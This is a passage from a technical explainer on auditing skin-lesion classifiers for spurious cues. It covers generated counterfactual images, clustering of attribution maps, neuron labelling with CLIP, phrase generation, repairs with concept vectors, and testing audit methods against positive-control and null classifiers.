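| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | Malignant, for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | Malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
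| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Not in guidelines, but may indicate sun damage |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant on ordinary photographs | No established use |
| Net-like texture of the surrounding skin | Benign, for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Pink tint | Depends on the classifier | No established use |
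| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant, on ordinary photographs | No established use |

The classifiers' responses to the lesion were more alike than their responses to the surrounding skin. This makes sense if they learned real signs of melanoma from all the datasets but different accidental cues from each.

The dermatologists usually agreed with the classifiers about which version of an image looked more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, where agreement was worse than chance. ModelDerm had no dermoscopic images in its training data. Scanoma had the highest agreement on both kinds of image, but other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma, so a classifier that agrees more with dermatologists isn't necessarily more accurate.

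The redrawn images can also suggest why a classifier got a particular case wrong. Scanoma classified one harmless lesion as malignant, apparently partly because of the lesion's dark colour and irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the research team would have made the same mistake, since they said they would have biopsied it. Another of Scanoma's false alarms seems partly due to the surrounding skin, which lacked a clear net-like texture. ModelDerm missed a melanoma that it would have recognised if the image had shown a lighter lesion, more redness and less hair, although a dermatologist wouldn't normally take a lighter colour as a sign of melanoma.

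The ten most frequent features for dermoscopic images and the ten for ordinary photographs don't include rulers, ink, dark corners or coloured patches, all artifacts that other researchers have worried about. DeGrave and colleagues say that the method provides little information about features that are rare in the images, such as patches. But dark corners and ruler marks are common in the 2019 ISIC images, so rarity doesn't explain their absence well. Perhaps these classifiers don't use them, cropping removed many of them, or the generators can't easily add or remove them.

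### The test of colour and brightness

The researchers confirmed one of these findings separately, without using a generator. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount in various directions, including towards pink, and compared each classifier's output before and after.

Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's output toward benign and Scanoma's toward malignant, which matched the dermatologists' readings of the redrawn images. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. The outputs moved in the same directions when the researchers shifted the colour by other methods. This is strong evidence that the classifiers rely on colour balance, which can vary with the lighting or the camera settings.

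It is weaker evidence about the surrounding skin, because the shift also changed the colour of the lesion and the classifiers may have been responding to that. Shifting the colour only outside the lesion would help separate the two effects.

They also tried to confirm the effect of brightness by lightening or darkening ordinary photographs in three ways, but the conclusions depended on the method. This matters because the dermatologists had often noted darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions, especially for SIIM-ISIC. If the cause is skin tone, the classifier might call more harmless lesions malignant on people with darker skin. But the cause could also be shadow or exposure, and in some images the darkening was just around the lesion and made it look bigger. The preprint presented the finding as an insight into how bias against darker skin may arise. The dissertation more cautiously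 says that further studies are needed to tell skin tone from lighting.

DeGrave and colleagues did not confirm the effects of hair, brown spots or skin texture in this way. They argue that existing techniques can't reliably change most of the features they found without changing others. This argument is convincing for an irregular pigment network but less so for hair, because a doctor could photograph a lesion, shave the skin around it and photograph it again, much as Winkler and colleagues did with ink.

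### What a dermatologist can and can't add

Dermatologists contribute mainly by naming the change. A program can calculate that thousands of pixels became slightly redder, but a dermatologist can tell whether this is inflamed skin, widened blood vessels or a pink tint over the whole photograph. DeGrave and colleagues also tried three kinds of attribution map on SIIM-ISIC, including Grad-CAM, but could learn only that the classifier might be focusing on the lesion. From counterfactual versions of the same images, they could identify darker pigment, several colours, redness and a blue-white veil.

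The dermatologist can also judge whether a feature is medically relevant, although this isn't always clear. Brown spots on the skin around a lesion may be a sign of sun damage, a risk factor for melanoma. They aren't in the diagnostic guidelines, but DeGrave cites a later study in which skin around melanomas showed sun damage more often than skin around harmless moles. A classifier that uses brown spots may be using either a shortcut or a sign that dermatologists have overlooked.

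Explaining why the classifier learned a feature is harder. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior researchers, suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, so the classifier learned to associate hair with melanoma. This could explain some of the results on ordinary photographs. But on dermoscopic images, hair was usually more prominent in the benign versions, which would require the opposite correlation. Checking this would require counting the hairy images in the training data.

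A dermatologist can't tell from a pair of images which change moved the output. Suppose the benign version has a logit of −2 and the malignant version +2, and the dermatologist notes a darker lesion, a pinker tint and less hair. Perhaps the darker lesion added 3, the tint added 1 and the hair made no difference. The dermatologist would still record all three features, and each record would count equally towards that feature's score. Separating their effects would require images with only some of the changes. Testing all eight combinations of the three changes would also show whether one change has a bigger effect when another is present.

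How often dermatologists mention a feature can also be a poor guide to the size of its effect. They noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on DeepDerm. This comparison is tentative because the outputs of different classifiers aren't strictly comparable.

The visible changes may not be the ones that affect the classifier's output. DeGrave mentions that changes too small for people to see can greatly affect a classifier, and the training objective doesn't rule them out. A generator could draw a slightly darker lesion and add an invisible pattern that causes most of the change in output, and the dermatologist would record only the darker lesion. The best check is to reproduce the recorded change by other means, as the researchers did with colour.

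For these reasons, it seems best to treat the dermatologists' findings as hypotheses. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes the results of a similar method as hypotheses about which visual signals are correlated with the task.

### The generator's own habits

A feature may keep appearing in the redrawn images because the classifier relies on it or because it is easy for the generator to draw. Suppose a classifier would respond equally to a darker lesion and a more irregular border. If darkening is easier, the generator may darken every lesion and leave every border unchanged. The auditor would then correctly conclude that the classifier uses darkness, but might wrongly conclude that it ignores borders.

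The *S* term probably encourages this. It requires the generator to be able to undo the change, rather than directly comparing the malignant version with the original. The generator can easily undo a pink tint by shifting the colour back, but to undo the erasure of a ruler, it would have to redraw every tick mark in the right place. The method may therefore be better at finding colour shifts than at finding the kinds of objects that attribution maps highlight well.

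DeGrave acknowledges that generators of this design have a similar limitation. They struggle with large changes of shape and may be unlikely to change the size of a lesion. This is a serious gap because a classifier could plausibly use size.

Comparing the benign and malignant versions removes only generator biases that affect both equally. If the generator tends to darken lesions rather than reshape them, the two versions will still differ because of it. DeGrave and colleagues also retrained a generator for Scanoma and found that the important differences remained. Those differences therefore probably weren't accidents of one training run, but generators with the same design and objective are likely to have the same biases.

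More realistic images wouldn't solve the problem. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly tell its redrawn retinal images from real ones. Such realism makes the images easier to interpret, but even a perfectly realistic image can contain a change that the classifier ignores. Rahman and colleagues showed experimentally that giving a generator a separate control for each feature doesn't necessarily help either.

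### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that using a generator to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another. When the redrawn image gets a different diagnosis, it is hard to tell whether the changes reflect the classifier, the generator's learned model of a typical image or a quirk of training. They add that generators need a lot of data, which is often scarce in medicine, and that a realistic image can hide the evidence the classifier used.

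Their alternative takes that evidence from real images. The researchers run a program called ReX in advance on every training image that the classifier labels malignant. ReX covers parts of the image and searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the diagnosis when everything else is covered. In a stricter version, removing those pixels from the original image must also change the diagnosis.

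To alter a benign image, the program finds the most similar malignant one and looks up the pixel values that ReX selected. It then places a small rectangle on the benign image and moves the pixels inside it towards those values in steps. For example, if the selected values are 60, 90 and 150, a pixel at 180 would first move towards 150 and then towards 90. The program checks the diagnosis after each step and tries a larger rectangle if the diagnosis never changes. This method doesn't require training a generator, and it always gives the same result for the same image.

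Kelly and colleagues tested this on 277 skin images that a classifier had labeled benign. The stricter version changed the classifier's diagnosis for 67% of them while keeping the images fairly close to the originals. Two methods that use generators succeeded less often when their images had to stay that close. They succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, but the result sometimes looked like a completely different lesion.

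One of the two generators also produced images that were much more similar to each other than the originals were. It had apparently learned a single transformation and applied it to every image, which is a clear example of a pattern that comes from the generator itself. But the researchers trained both generators with default settings on a small dataset and didn't test the one DeGrave and colleagues built. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a carefully trained generator would have the same problem.

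The new method keeps the selected pixel values but discards their arrangement, so it can transfer the colours of a malignant lesion but not its pigment network or the tick marks on a ruler. A rectangle with hard edges is also an artifact, and the classifier may respond to the edges. The program can smooth them, but only after the diagnosis has changed. The pixels that ReX selects may also depend on how the classifier responds to covered areas, which are usually black and could resemble a dark lesion.

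It helps that the auditor can choose which part of the image to change. If changing only the surrounding skin turns a benign diagnosis into a malignant one, the classifier must be responding to something outside the lesion, and the auditor doesn't have to worry about what a generator did elsewhere in the image. A dermatologist would still have to describe the change, and small shifts in pixel values may not look like anything dermatologists have a name for. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

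## Finding artifacts that nobody listed

Counterfactual images can reveal an artifact that nobody listed, but a dermatologist may have to compare hundreds of pairs to find it. In other methods, a computer first groups photographs, neurons or phrases, and a person then looks through the groups for anything that isn't a sign of disease.

### Clustering attribution maps

If a classifier recognises some melanomas by the lesion and others by a ruler beside it, the attribution maps of the two groups should differ. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) can find such groups before anyone knows what the images in them have in common. *Ensuring medical AI safety* uses it at the start of a pipeline that finds shortcuts, labels the affected images and repairs the network.

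The auditor picks one diagnosis, because a mixture would mostly produce one cluster per diagnosis. The program then computes a map for each image by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the logit, divides it among the units of the layer below according to their contributions, and repeats this down to the pixels. If *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the scores for two images, the distance between them is

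*d*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − (*r*ᵢ · *r*ⱼ) / (|*r*ᵢ| |*r*ⱼ|)

which is 0 for maps with the same pattern and 1 for maps with no bright pixels in common. A clustering program groups the images that are close together, and the auditor opens the images in any cluster that lies apart from the rest.

Comparing maps pixel by pixel works only if the artifact is always in the same place. Suppose a network relies entirely on a ruler in two photographs, but the ruler is at the top of one and at the bottom of the other. The distance between the maps is then 1, as if the images were unrelated.

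The pipeline therefore also compares the scores of units inside the network, using each unit's highest score anywhere in the image. Suppose one unit responds to tick marks and another to dark pigment. The two ruler images might score (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2), and an image diagnosed from its pigment might score (0.1, 0.9). The ruler images are now only 0.01 apart, while the first ruler image is 0.77 from the pigment image.

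The researchers pasted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, into 20% of the melanoma images, trained a network on the altered dataset, and tried both versions on it. The pixel maps grouped images with the circle but scattered the ones with rulers. The internal scores grouped both, and also produced a cluster with a different type of black circle that was apparently natural.

The same scores can group neurons (also called units) instead of images. Two neurons are close together if they matter for the same images. The table lists the suspicious clusters in a network trained on the unaltered ISIC images.

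| Diagnosis | Clusters of images | Clusters of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Rulers | Rulers, bluish tint |
| Nevus | Band-aids | Rulers, band-aids, white hair or lines |
| Benign keratosis (a harmless growth) | Reflections, skin markers | Reflections, rulers |

Neurons for rulers appeared under all three diagnoses, and the sets for melanoma and benign keratosis were identical. The network may use rulers in several ways, but these clusters come from attribution scores, so they could be false alarms.

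A person also has to decide what each cluster means. A bluish tint among melanomas could come from the lighting, or it could be a blue-whitish veil, which is a real sign of melanoma. *Ensuring medical AI safety* acknowledges that an unusual cluster may reflect valid medical reasoning that the network rarely uses.

Looking for unusual clusters can miss the most common shortcuts. In a network that reads heart recordings, the researchers planted static noise in half of the recordings with one condition. The noisy recordings formed a cluster, but it didn't stand out because it reflected how the network treated half of the cases. Coloured patches could be missed in the same way, since 46% of the benign images that Nauta and colleagues retrieved had one. Another method in the pipeline describes both typical and unusual groups. It found the planted noise and, in the skin network, a group of nevi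 that the network seemed to recognise by red skin.

Once a cluster has supplied some examples, the pipeline uses a concept activation vector (CAV) to find more images with the same artifact. For rulers, the CAV ranked the images with an AUC of about 1.00. A relevance map for the CAV then outlines the artifact, so researchers can cut it out and paste it into other photographs.

### Matching neurons to words

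In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) label neurons using a second network, a CLIP model. CLIP models learn from captioned images to assign similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, to a picture and a phrase that describes it.

For each neuron in the skin network, the program finds the 20 test images that activate it most and crops them to the parts responsible. The CLIP model converts the crops to embeddings, and their average, *e*, represents the neuron. If *t* is the embedding of a phrase and *t*₀ is the embedding of an empty one, the phrase's score is

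score = cos(*e*, *t*) − cos(*e*, *t*₀)

where cos is the cosine similarity, 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.31 to "ruler", 0.24 to "irregular border" and 0.22 to the empty phrase. The scores are 0.09 and 0.02, so the neuron gets the label "ruler". If no phrase scores high enough, the neuron stays unlabelled. Relevance propagation then estimates how much each neuron matters for a diagnosis.

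Dreyer and colleagues applied this to a network that separates melanomas from all other diagnoses in the 2019 ISIC images, using a CLIP model trained on skin lesions. They found a neuron for a scale bar, one for a blue band-aid and one for red skin. The band-aid and red-skin neurons mattered most for the "other" class, and the scale-bar neuron slightly more for melanoma. These rankings use each neuron's highest importance in any single test image, so a neuron that mattered a lot in one image could rank above one that mattered a little in hundreds.

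All three artifacts were on the list that the researchers gave the program, so it didn't discover them. The researchers had collected spurious concepts from earlier papers, and their phrases included "measurement scale bar", "blue coloured band-aid or patch" and "red skin". The program found which of a layer's 512 neurons matched these phrases.

An artifact missing from the list can also get a misleading label. The list has no phrase for gel bubbles, which Bissoto and colleagues counted among their seven artifacts. A neuron that responds to bubbles might match "white dots", which is listed as a possible sign of disease. The auditor would then have no reason to inspect the neuron.

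Unlabelled neurons are more promising for discovery. Like ICON's unexplained share, they suggest that the list is incomplete, but each one also comes with images that an auditor can inspect. Dreyer and colleagues inspected such images for a network trained on everyday photographs. Some neurons that mattered for the class "ox" matched none of the researchers' phrases, and their images showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. The researchers then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox. "Ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of these pictures.

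This is a better example of discovery than the skin results, which all came from neurons that matched the list. The skin network may also have been unusually easy to label. Dreyer and colleagues trained it with a penalty that keeps most activations low, and they found in other experiments that this penalty makes neurons more specific. An ordinary skin classifier might have more neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as rulers and hair.

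### Scoring images for thousands of phrases

An image-text model, such as the dermatology model MONET, published in 2024, can also score the photographs themselves for concepts written as text. An auditor can score every image in an archive for thousands of phrases and compare the average scores between diagnoses. If "purple ink" averages 0.27 for melanomas and 0.21 for nevi, purple ink may be more common beside melanomas. Comparing scores for the images that a classifier gets right with those it gets wrong could suggest which concepts affect its answers.

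With a long list of phrases, the auditor doesn't have to anticipate artifacts as well as with a short one, but more phrases will match by accident. If none of 5,000 phrases had anything to do with the diagnosis, about 250 would pass a statistical test at the usual 5% level. Even a genuine match is only a correlation, so the auditor still has to test whether the classifier relies on an artifact such as ink.

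### Generating phrases from the images

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train a multimodal model, which takes images and text and answers in text, to write the phrases itself. For each training image, the model writes 16 descriptions. A separate CLIP model scores each one by how well it picks out its own image *x* from a batch of 1,300:

*R* = ln [exp(*t* · *v*ₓ / 0.07) / Σ exp(*t* · *v* / 0.07)]

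Here *t* is the description's embedding, *v*ₓ is the embedding of the image paired with it, and the sum runs over the embeddings *v* of all images in the batch. Each dot product is a cosine similarity because the embeddings have length 1.

Suppose a batch has only four images, and one description has a similarity of 0.35 to its own image and 0.28 to each of the others. Its score is about −0.74. A vaguer description with a similarity of 0.35 to all four images scores −1.39. Training makes the model more likely to write the first description and less likely to write the second. The researchers repeated the cycle ten times.

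The model was trained on photographs of plants and animals, then used on 29,967 ISIC images without further training. It was given no artifact names and no labels showing which images had patches. Its output included the phrases "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture".

This comes closer to discovery than matching neurons to a prepared list, although the researchers chose a dataset already known for its coloured patches. They also needed labels to pick the useful phrases. They grouped the phrases into clusters and kept the ten that best identified images from SONIC, a collection of benign lesions photographed with patches. An auditor who didn't know about the patches would have lacked these labels and had to notice the phrases among all the others.

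With the ten clusters, the program flagged 6,463 training images. Of these, 95.5% came from the patch collection (precision), and the program flagged 83.4% of that collection (recall). If both figures refer to the training images, it missed about 1,200 images with patches.

Xiang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained the classifier, a logistic regression on each image's similarity to the phrases. They then inserted patches beside the melanomas in test images that the classifier had diagnosed correctly. With the patches added, it missed 74.9% of these melanomas before the filtering and still missed 59.9% afterwards.

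The improvement may not be entirely due to removing the patches. Nearly all the removed images were benign, so malignant images made up a larger share of the rest, which would make a retrained classifier more likely to call any lesion malignant. Removing the same number of benign images without patches would have been a useful comparison. The two percentages may also refer to different sets of melanomas, because the researchers tested each classifier only on the melanomas it had classified correctly.

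The experiment doesn't show that the special training was needed, either. Both classifiers used phrases from the trained model, and a model without that training might have mentioned the patches too. In a separate comparison on 39 images of other subjects, people preferred the trained model's descriptions 96% of the time. But they had been told to treat anything about the background as low quality, and an auditor looking for patches needs the background described.

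### What a repair can confirm

A cluster, label or phrase only suggests an artifact that the network may be using. The auditor can test that suspicion by repairing the network, if they predict the result beforehand. If a network uses coloured patches, removing that shortcut should reduce the effect of inserted patches on its diagnoses and leave its diagnoses of images without patches much the same.

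Dreyer and colleagues switched off 40 neurons that they had labelled as responding to artifacts, out of 512 in the layer before the output. This made the network only slightly less sensitive to inserted artifacts. The labels may have been correct, but most of the artifacts' effect must have passed through other neurons.

Reddening the images also had an unexpected effect. The relevance scores linked red skin to the "other" class, so reddening an image should have made the network less likely to diagnose melanoma. But when the researchers reddened images of other diagnoses, the repaired network's accuracy fell by more than 20% because it called more of them melanoma. This shows that the network is sensitive to redness, but it doesn't confirm that the network treats red skin as a sign of a harmless lesion. The researchers tinted the whole image, so the redder lesion may have caused the false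 alarms.

Retraining worked much better. Dreyer and colleagues removed images with the artifacts and pasted artifacts into other training images at random, and the new network was far less sensitive to them. This is a good repair, but it is weak evidence that the first network relied on those artifacts, since the same retraining would probably make any network less sensitive to them.

The planted circle in *Ensuring medical AI safety* provides a clearer test, because the researchers knew what the network had learned. When they added the circle to every test image, the accuracy of one network fell from 87% to 28%, and it called 85% of the other lesions melanoma, compared with 2% before. One repair leaves the network's weights alone and changes its activations:

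*a′* = *a* − λ*h*

Here *h* is the CAV for the circle, and λ sets the activation along it to the average for images without a circle. A version that makes this change only under certain conditions, such as when the CAV detects the circle, raised accuracy to 60% on images with the circle and left it at 87% on clean images.

Applying the change to every image can damage other features. Suppose the circle raises the first of two units, dark pigment raises the second, and the melanoma logit is their sum. The CAV is imprecise and points along (0.8, 0.6). A melanoma without a circle has activations of (0, 5) and a logit of 5. Its activation along the CAV is 3, and setting this to 0 changes the activations to (−2.4, 3.2) and lowers the logit to 0.8.

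*Ensuring medical AI safety* calls this collateral damage. In a chest X-ray network, removing the direction for a planted increase in brightness drastically reduced accuracy on ordinary images. An auditor who sees such a drop may wrongly conclude that the network depended on the artifact, when the repair had actually removed a real sign of disease.

In another skin network, the same kind of repair did best on two measures of artifact use, but the network remained inaccurate on images with the circle. The paper's explanation is that changing activations doesn't let the network learn a better way to diagnose those images. One of the measures was a TCAV score, which would probably improve after almost any edit that removes a direction similar to the CAV, so the diagnoses are better evidence.

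Some repairs can't begin until someone has identified the artifact. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) edit the weights of one layer so that the network processes an image with an artifact more like the same image without it. Their method can find the best layer to edit, but someone first has to remove the artifact from a photograph. They report that a single cleaned image can be enough.

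### Recovery and discovery

A method recovers an artifact if it finds one that the researchers already knew about. It discovers an artifact if it leads them to one they didn't know about and a separate test then confirms that the network relies on it. Most of the skin results are recoveries, because rulers, band-aids, coloured patches and skin markers were all familiar from earlier work.

Recovery is still useful evidence, because a method that can't find a ruler is unlikely to find something subtler. But recovery is easier than discovery, even for a method that doesn't use a list. Someone who has read about rulers will immediately recognise a cluster of ruler images, but may mistake a cluster from one clinic with slightly greenish lighting for an ordinary set of moles.

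The best candidates for discovery are the reflections, the white hair or lines, and the bluish tint in the clusters of *Ensuring medical AI safety*. But the paper reports repairs only for planted artifacts, so these natural ones are still only suspected. The tint would be fairly easy to test by shifting the colour of the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with pink.

In a blind test, the people looking for artifacts would not know which ones had been planted. One team could train 20 skin-lesion classifiers, plant an artifact in the training images for half of them, and check that those networks rely on it. Some of the artifacts should be hard to name or locate, such as a faint colour cast or a loss of sharpness. A second team would receive the networks and some images without knowing how many networks relied on a planted artifact. For each network, it would have to write down a specific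 claim, such as "a green cast raises the melanoma logit", before seeing the answer. The score would count false alarms as well as correct claims.

None of the three skin studies described here worked this way. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, the same researchers planted the circle and interpreted the clusters. DeGrave and colleagues came closer, because their dermatologists didn't know which classifier they were looking at, but there was no known answer to check their descriptions against. Adebayo and colleagues kept a planted artifact secret from some participants in their user study, but that study used photographs of dogs. Researchers have also run blind auditing games with language models.

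A blind test should include a third team that sees the images but has no interpretability method. If 46% of the benign images have a coloured patch, someone who looks at 50 of them will see a patch in about 23. A method that reports the same patches after days of computing hasn't helped the auditor find them, although it may help show whether the network uses them.

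## Testing the audit itself with control classifiers

A blind test would assess a whole audit, including the people who carry it out. Researchers can test an audit method with fewer resources by applying it to classifiers for which they already know the right answer. Laboratories check their procedures in a similar way. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from growing a protective layer called biofilm. Some wells on the plate get an antibiotic known to prevent biofilm completely, and others get no compound. If biofilm grows despite the antibiotic, or fails to grow where there is no compound, the results for the new compounds may be unreliable.

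A positive control is a classifier that researchers trained to detect a known target, such as dark pigment. A working audit should report that target. A null classifier is trained on shuffled labels and shows what the audit reports when there is nothing to find. An audit needs both, because a method that reported every feature would pass every test with a positive control, and a method that reported nothing would pass every test with a null classifier.

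Null classifiers matter because an analysis can find convincing patterns even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper reports a similar result for a language model. Linear probes at every layer could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes at the same layer in 100 copies of the network with random weights.

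Rahman and colleagues tested three methods on skin-lesion classifiers, using both kinds of control. The first was a counterfactual audit, which changes a generated image and measures the effect on the classifier's logit. The second was TCAV, and the third was a regression that predicts the logit from concept scores for real photographs.

### An image generator with seven knobs

The counterfactual audit uses the diffusion model described earlier. Its seven settings match the items on a checklist that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation, scar-like areas, blue-whitish veil, streaks, and dots and globules. Dermatologists call the scar-like areas "regression structures", a term unrelated to statistical regression.

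To train the generator, Rahman and colleagues needed a score for every concept in thousands of ISIC images. Experts had scored only the much smaller Derm7pt dataset, so the researchers trained a labelling network on the experts' labels and used it to score the ISIC images. They separately trained a checking network on the same labels to test what the generator's knobs did.

The main problem is cross-talk, where turning one knob changes several concepts. Raising pigmentation increased the veil score more than twice as much as the pigmentation score. The knob for scar-like areas also increased the veil score, by 2.2 standard deviations, and the knob for blood vessels lowered the pigment-network score by 1.1.

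The researchers concentrated on the knobs for pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation and scar-like areas, each of which raised the score for its own concept more than any other knob did. This is a fairly weak requirement, because a knob can meet it and still affect another concept more than its own. The pigmentation knob, for example, has a larger effect on the veil than on pigmentation.

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports similar cross-talk in generated chest X-rays. With standard guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the instructions on the image, changing whether the X-ray showed a disease also shifted signs of the patient's race and sex. Guiding the attributes separately reduced these shifts and changed the disease at least as effectively. Rahman and colleagues also used standard guidance, so separate guidance might help their generator.

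### A positive control with the wrong target

Rahman and colleagues coded the criteria for passing before they ran the audit. They would turn each knob from 0 to 1 from four starting points, two based on real images and two on exaggerated profiles of a melanoma and a benign lesion. A positive control would pass if the target's knob caused the largest significant rise in the logit from at least three of the four starting points. A null classifier would pass if its largest effect was less than a quarter of the typical effect for the melanoma classifiers.

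To make each positive control, they ranked the training images by score for one concept, either pigmentation or the blue-whitish veil, and trained a classifier to tell the top quarter from the bottom quarter. The audit failed this test because the veil control failed from all four starting points, although the pigmentation control passed from all four.

The veil control had probably learned a feature other than the veil. Only 41 of the 33,126 ISIC images had a veil score of at least 0.5, so hardly any images in the top quarter can have had a clear veil. The top and bottom quarters differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in their veil scores, but by 1.22 in their blood vessel scores, so a classifier could separate them using the vessels alone. The audit's results fit this explanation, because the vessel knob raised the classifier's logit by 4.9 and the veil knob by only 1.2.

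However, the pigmentation knob also raised the logit by 4.9, which suggests that the generator was part of the problem. When the generator increases pigmentation, it also produces a strong veil, so even a perfect veil detector might have responded more to the pigmentation knob than to the veil knob.

TCAV passed with both controls, but this is weak evidence in its favour. The images that defined "veil" for TCAV were chosen using the same scores that supplied the positive control's training labels. If the high-scoring images differ from the others mainly in their blood vessels, TCAV will link its "veil" concept to the control's predictions even if neither has captured the veil. A positive control that has learned the wrong feature can therefore cause a good method to fail the audit or a bad one to pass.

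### How matching works

Rahman and colleagues fixed this by matching each image that scores high for the target with one that scores low for the target but similarly for the other concepts. In this invented example, the target is pigmentation, there are only two other concepts, and scores are measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Image | Pigmentation | Blood vessels | Pigment network |
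|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | High | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| C | High | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | Low | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| E | Low | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| F | Low | −1.1 | −0.2 |

Before matching, the images with high pigmentation have an average vessel score of 0.57, compared with −0.27 for the others. A classifier could use this difference of 0.84 instead of the pigmentation. The nearest match for A is D, at a distance of

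√[(1.0 − 0.9)² + (0.2 − 0.0)²] ≈ 0.22

and C matches E equally well. Only F is left for B, at a distance of 2.33, so the researcher discards both. In the remaining pairs, the average vessel scores are 0.25 and 0.15, and the average pigment-network scores are the same. Pigmentation is now the only one of the three concepts that reliably separates the two groups.

Rahman and colleagues matched images on all six other concepts and required both images in a pair to have the same melanoma label. They usually discarded pairs more than 0.5 apart. The resulting groups differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target concept and by no more than 0.16 in any other concept. They trained four classifiers for each of the four concepts, three with one network design and one with another.

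The counterfactual audit recovered the target in all 16 control classifiers. But these controls were trained on scores from the labelling network, which was also used to train the generator. If that network scored dark hair as pigmentation, the generator's pigmentation knob would produce hair, the control would learn to detect hair, and the audit would pass without having tested pigmentation.

The researchers therefore built more controls using the checking network's scores. The audit recovered the target in all 12 controls for pigment network, blood vessels and pigmentation. The researchers couldn't test scar-like areas because matching produced only 37 training pairs, fewer than the minimum of 50 they had set in advance.

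| Test | Counterfactual audit | TCAV | Regression on concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched pigmentation control | Passed | Passed | No rule set |
| Unmatched veil control | Failed | Passed | No rule set |
| Controls matched with the labelling network | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Controls matched with the checking network | 12 of 12 | Not tested | 12 of 12 |
| Agreement between retrained classifiers (1 is perfect) | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.98 |

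The last row compares how a method ranked its results for two classifiers that differed only in their random training seed. TCAV's rankings were the least consistent. As explained earlier, its scores saturate at 0 or 1 in some networks, but this can't account for most of its five failures, because four of them were in the design where scores don't saturate.

The regression's 12 successes are partly circular, because the regression used the checking network's scores to predict the output of classifiers trained on those scores. The counterfactual audit's 12 successes are better evidence, but they count as closer to three independent successes, because the four classifiers for each concept learned from the same pairs of images and would probably share any mistake in the matching.

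The checking network is also imperfect. It was trained on the same Derm7pt images as the labelling network, so the two may make the same errors. On 200 images from another centre, it was barely better than chance at telling atypical pigment networks from typical ones, with an AUC of 0.58. When one network scored the pairs that the other had matched, some concepts still differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations. Rahman and colleagues point out that, even with good labels, they know what a control learned to predict but not how it does so.

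### What the null classifiers revealed

The audit originally had one null classifier, trained on shuffled labels, which passed only when effects were measured in raw logits. Its largest effect was 0.09 logits, compared with a typical 3.99 for the melanoma classifiers. But a network learns little from shuffled labels, and this one's logits hardly varied between images. Their standard deviation was 0.12, so a change of 0.09 was about three quarters of the usual variation. When the researchers divided each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's own logits, the null classifier's largest effect was 47% of the typical value for the melanoma classifiers, above the 25% limit.

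They then trained 17 more null classifiers, making 18 in total. The audit's significance test reported a positive effect for 13% of the combinations of classifier, knob and starting point. These results may be correct for those particular classifiers, because a network trained on shuffled labels still turns every image into a number, and that number may consistently rise as a lesion gets darker. Testing many generated lesions on one network can establish that it responds to a knob, but not that it learned the response from the diagnoses.

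Pigmentation had the largest effect in 11 of the 18 null classifiers, perhaps because that knob changes so much of the image. Readers would probably have found this ranking medically sensible for a melanoma classifier. Under the rule for positive controls, four null classifiers would have counted as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

The researchers separated real controls from null classifiers much better with a standardised margin:

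margin = (effect of the target's knob − largest effect of any other knob) / standard deviation of the classifier's logits

Suppose that in a real control, the target's knob raises the logit by 6, the next most effective knob raises it by 3.5, and the standard deviation is 2.5. The margin is then (6 − 3.5)/2.5 = 1. In a null classifier, the corresponding figures might be 0.05, 0.04 and 0.1, for a margin of 0.1. The target ranks first in both classifiers, but its lead is clear only in the real control.

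All 16 controls for pigment network and blood vessels, and seven of the eight for pigmentation, had larger margins than any null classifier. The four controls for scar-like areas had margins between −0.06 and 0.04, because another knob had almost the same effect as the target's knob. The original rule counted all four as successes, so its score of 16 out of 16 makes the audit look better than it was.

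A shuffled comparison can also show that a method works for one type of model and not another. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction and the Limits of SHAP* (2026) tested SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, on models that predict which tumour fragments will provoke an immune response. SHAP measured the importance of each column of data. In four of the five models with a separate weight for each gene, a shuffled column got about the same share of importance as the real one. In models built from decision trees, the real column got 2.3 to 4.3 times the shuffled column's share. Null classifiers should therefore have the same design as the classifiers under audit.

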